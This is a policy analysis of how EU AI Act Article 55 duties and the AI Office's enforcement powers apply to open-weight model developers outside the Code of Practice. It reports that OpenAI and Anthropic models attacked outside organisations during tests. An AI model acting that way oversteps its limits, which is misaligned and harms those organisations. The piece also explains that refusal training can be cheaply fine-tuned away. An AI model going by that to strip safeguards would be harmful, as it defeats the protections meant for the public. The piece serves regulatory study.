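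DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM) were not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, nor was any other major Chinese developer. They also stayed out of the labelling code. Huxiu suggests that signing EU codes and promoting their open weights in Europe might prompt the Chinese government to restrict the export of those weights, which may explain both decisions. European regulators will assess non-signatories case by case.

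Their absence from the Code matters because Europeans use their models. Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to a DeepSeek model. Companies can also run these models on their own hardware, where no foreign government can cut them off. That became a selling point after the United States briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. There is no obvious reason it would be easier to track in Europe.

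### Which of their models carry systemic risk

The rules apply wherever the provider is established, as the European Commission explains, but Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk. Huxiu puts the threshold of 10^25 operations at roughly 70 billion parameters, which is misleading. By the usual estimate, a model of that size crosses the threshold only if its training data exceeds

10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 2.4 × 10^13 tokens,

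or 24 trillion. Many Chinese models also have a mixture-of-experts design, so they use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only that share counts in the estimate. The figures that developers published with four well-known models give these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
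| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Meta's model is at almost four times the threshold, while the three Chinese models are at a third to a half of it. Unless the Commission designates those three as models with systemic risk, their providers have only the duties in Article 53.

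These models are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones such as DeepSeek V4 and Muse Spark 1.2 may be close to the threshold or over it, but confirming this would take reliable figures for their training. The estimate also leaves out some training. Under the Commission's guidelines, any later development by the original provider counts as part of the same model, so a long round of reinforcement learning could push a model over the threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that a provider's own estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore still be over the threshold, because the true figure might be 30% higher.

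The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results, number of users or access to tools. It does not appear to have publicly designated any Meta or Chinese open-weight model.

Llama 3.1 405B is thus the clearest case, but it was on the market before August 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Orrick adds that providers of such older models don't have to retrain them if that isn't feasible, but must disclose and justify any missing information. Because Llama 3.1 405B's weights have circulated since 2024, compliance may consist mostly of documentation.

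### The same duties by other means

Article 55(2) requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The provider's duties do not change, but it can use different methods from the Code's to meet them.

In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission says that a provider outside the Code must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and should explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code and explains each difference.

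The provider may have to report before the AI Office asks, but the legal basis for this is weak. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify a legal basis for requiring information from non-signatories except on request. Article 55(2) arguably supplies one, since a provider can't demonstrate compliance without giving information, but it sets no deadline or format. A provider could argue that it may publish the weights first and explain itself when asked, which for an open release would be too late to prevent harm.

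"Adequate" should mean adequate for complying with Article 55, so a substitute can differ from the Code and still pass. In practice, providers will find it hard to avoid comparison with the Code, because a gap analysis starts from the Code's measures and they have to explain why anything less demanding is enough.

The European Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models. It will typically need more detail from them, including about modifications over a model's entire lifecycle. The FAQ does not specify whose modifications this covers. A provider can easily describe its own updates, but it cannot list every change others have made to published weights. A sensible answer would cover the provider's own changes and the public ones it can find, such as popular "uncensored" copies, with test results for the most capable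 versions. Orrick suggests that providers consider licence terms requiring people who modify a model to report back on its performance, though this would help only where people follow the terms.

### A gap analysis for an invented model

Suppose a company outside the EU has trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. It wants to publish the weights and has not signed the Code. Its testers have fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, and found it weak in biology but strong in hacking. The core of its gap analysis might look like this:

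| Topic | The Code's measure | The company's substitute | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Measure 4.1: risk tiers based on what the model can do, with a safety margin | For biology, a limit on how much the model helps beginners | A dated record that it set the limit before testing, reasons for the limit, and a large enough study |
| Testing without safeguards | Appendix 3: thorough elicitation, with outside evaluators | The same tests, run only by an internal team that is separate from the developers | Full methods and results, and the fine-tuned version for the AI Office to check |
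| Robustness | Measure 5.1: safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning | Refusal training, plus a licence that forbids removing it | Proof that the risk stays acceptable after a fine-tuning attack |
| Monitoring | Measure 3.5: monitoring after release, with access for outside evaluators | Weekly searches for modified versions, and new tests every three months | Search records, test results and what the company did about them |
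| Incident reporting | Commitment 9: a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | One deadline of 5 days for all serious incidents | A channel for victims to reach the company, and a reason why 5 days is always fast enough |

The AI Office could plausibly accept the company's substitute for acceptance criteria. Measure 4.1 defines tiers by the model's abilities, whereas the company measures the model's effect on people. Two groups of beginners plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. One group has only the internet, and the other also has the fine-tuned model. The company commits in advance not to publish the model if it raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

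In the study, 22% of the first group succeed and 25% of the second, a difference of 3 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points. The true effect could therefore plausibly be as high as 6.7 points, which is below the limit and leaves some room for better tools after release. With only 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 11.7 points and the true effect could be as high as 14.7. The company would then have the same encouraging result but no good evidence that the model is under its limit.

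The AI Office could still object that 10 points is too much, or that the study doesn't show how much the model helps experts. The company would need to answer both objections, but a signatory would face similar questions about its tiers. Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate the risk but does not prescribe tiers. The company would need different criteria for loss of control, because a study of how well people perform with a model can't show whether the model would escape their control.

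Refusal training and a licence fail as a substitute for robustness. Suppose the company's limit for hacking is 60 tasks out of 100. The released version solves 8 because it refuses most of them, and the fine-tuned version solves 71. The company argues that its refusal training and licence prevent users from getting more than 8 tasks solved. By the usual estimate, removing the refusals with 10 million tokens of fine-tuning would take 1.8 × 10^19 operations, or about 13 chip-hours, which would cost $26 at the price assumed earlier. The licence forbids this, but the company cannot detect a breach.

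Measure 5.1 does not bind the company, but Article 55 still requires it to mitigate systemic risks that come from the model's use, and a safeguard that costs $26 to remove hardly does so. The company has to lower the result of 71, show that 71 is less dangerous than its own limit implies, or keep the weights private. Rewriting the gap analysis won't help, and the good result in biology doesn't reduce the hacking risk.

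The other three substitutes are harder to judge. The internal testing could pass if the results are detailed enough for others to reproduce. The monitoring plan looks reasonable for a model that the company does not host, though it gives outside evaluators no access to an unreleased version with fewer safeguards. The five-day reporting deadline is shorter than the Code's deadline for a death but longer than the two days the Code allows for an attack on a power grid. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". The company could match the Code by adopting a two-day deadline for critical infrastructure.

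### The AI Office's powers

If the AI Office doubts a gap analysis, it can use powers that have applied since August 2026. These powers are the same for signatories and non-signatories, but some work differently when the weights are public.

| Article | Power | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | Reaches what the weights don't reveal, such as the amount of training data |
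| 92 | Evaluate the model and request access to it | Anyone can download the published version, but unreleased versions require a request |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Can end the official download but can't remove copies |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Works the same way |

A request under *Article 91* (European Commission) must state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines for misleading answers. If this information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the AI Office may evaluate the model under *Article 92* (European Commission) after consulting the AI Board. Refusing information or access can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover under *Article 101*, the same maximum as for breaking the rules, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum for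 refusal as 1%.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) details the procedure for giving evaluators access to a model. Access may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider's employees have. For an open-weight provider, this probably covers any helpful-only version it has kept private. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing.

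Under the regulation, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs an initial finding that the provider has broken the rules and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health. This power suits open releases particularly well because it could stop a dangerous one before the weights are public, but only if the AI Office knows enough about the model in time. A signatory has to send the AI Office its Framework and Model Report by fixed dates, but for a non-signatory's model the Office may have little more than the notification that it has crossed the threshold, unless the Office asks for more.

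The Commission also has five years to impose a fine, starting when the infringement ends if it is continuing. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. An open-weight provider could therefore face a fine over a release long after newer models have replaced it.

### A representative in the EU

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule that a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The AI Office can contact the representative about any question of compliance. Under *Article 54*, if the representative has reason to believe the provider is breaking its obligations, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

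Providers of free and open-source models don't have to appoint an EU representative unless the model presents systemic risk. A Chinese developer of an open-source model therefore needs one only if the model is above the systemic-risk threshold. This is awkward for models near the threshold, because the AI Office may need to contact the developer to find out whether the model is above it.

The representative gives the AI Office a point of contact but little leverage. Article 101 allows fines on providers but does not mention representatives, so a provider with no money or property in the EU has little to lose there.

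### The first requests for information

The AI Office prefers to assess compliance through technical compliance dialogues and may use formal powers when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

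Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered four topics:

- how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

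Another set of questions, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions, because some reports give 30 as the total for all the requests combined.

The safety questions fit hosted models better than open-weight ones. Once a company has published its weights, it no longer has to prevent their theft, and it can't monitor most of their use. It can more easily answer the question about outside evaluators, at least for the published version. A question about fine-tuning attacks would reveal the most about an open-weight model. Virkkunen's account doesn't mention one, although the full questionnaires may include it.

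The Commission did not name the companies that received its information requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. Some Chinese open-weight publishers could well fit both descriptions, but so could Japanese or South Korean companies. Meta is another possible recipient. Borak lists its models among those involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the requests, and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

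OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only providers publicly named as recipients of information requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from both after their models attacked outside organisations during tests. The AI Office made the requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. In November, the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents had happened and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

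Both companies have signed the Code, and the incidents involved models on their own systems. None of these reports connects a request to an open-weight model. So far, there is no public example of the AI Office accepting or rejecting a gap analysis for published weights.

### Whether it costs more to stay outside

The argument that staying outside the Code is more burdensome rests mainly on the Commission's warnings. A non-signatory has to design its own methods, compare them with the Code and answer more questions. Christoph expects that Meta will have to either join or face heavier scrutiny.

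The first requests only partly support this. If they went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office, that contact mattered at least as much as a signature, and non-signatories can have it too. OpenAI and Anthropic also faced questions once something had gone wrong, even though they had signed. Staying outside the Code probably does add a burden, but nobody has measured it, and a company might keep it small by answering the AI Office promptly.

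Critics of enforcement can point to the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and others say that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. The AI Office can count an open-weight model's parameters itself, but a publisher can still hide whether the model has crossed the threshold by concealing the amount of training data.

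Foreign publishers may also be able to avoid the duties. According to Orrick, if a developer clearly excludes distribution in the EU, the company that brings the model into the EU market may become the provider instead. Meta has used such a restriction in its terms for the multimodal Llama 4 models, which withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU. A European company that built a product on such a model might then have to assess the model's systemic risk without knowing how the developer trained it. It is doubtful whether a clause that everyone ignores would count as clear exclusion. If it did, developers could publish weights worldwide and leave the Article 55 duties to whoever used them in Europe.

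Whether a company should sign the Code depends largely on what it has to lose. A company with a worldwide turnover of €150 billion and many European customers faces a maximum fine of €4.5 billion, which the Commission would have little trouble collecting. Meta clearly has a large European business to protect. So does Alibaba, to a lesser extent, through partners such as Siemens, which would be unlikely to keep building on a model the Commission had ordered off the market. For companies like these, signing may well be cheaper, provided their models could pass the Code's tests.

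A small laboratory with no office, customers or money in the EU can put its weights online, ignore the AI Office's letters and risk a fine that the Commission may never collect. It may not intend to write a gap analysis, in which case the cost of one will not persuade it to sign the Code.

The Commission might also hesitate to act against models that European companies depend on. Restricting a Chinese model would hurt the firms that chose it to avoid depending on the United States. These firms could also help with enforcement. Since July 2026, companies that build AI systems on another provider's model have been able to complain to the Commission if they think the provider has broken the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). But a company that likes a cheap and capable model has little reason to complain about it.

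The AI Office can download a foreign open-weight model, fine-tune it as an attacker would and learn how dangerous it is even if the provider never replies, which it can't do with a closed model. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the AI Office could at least warn national authorities and the companies using it.
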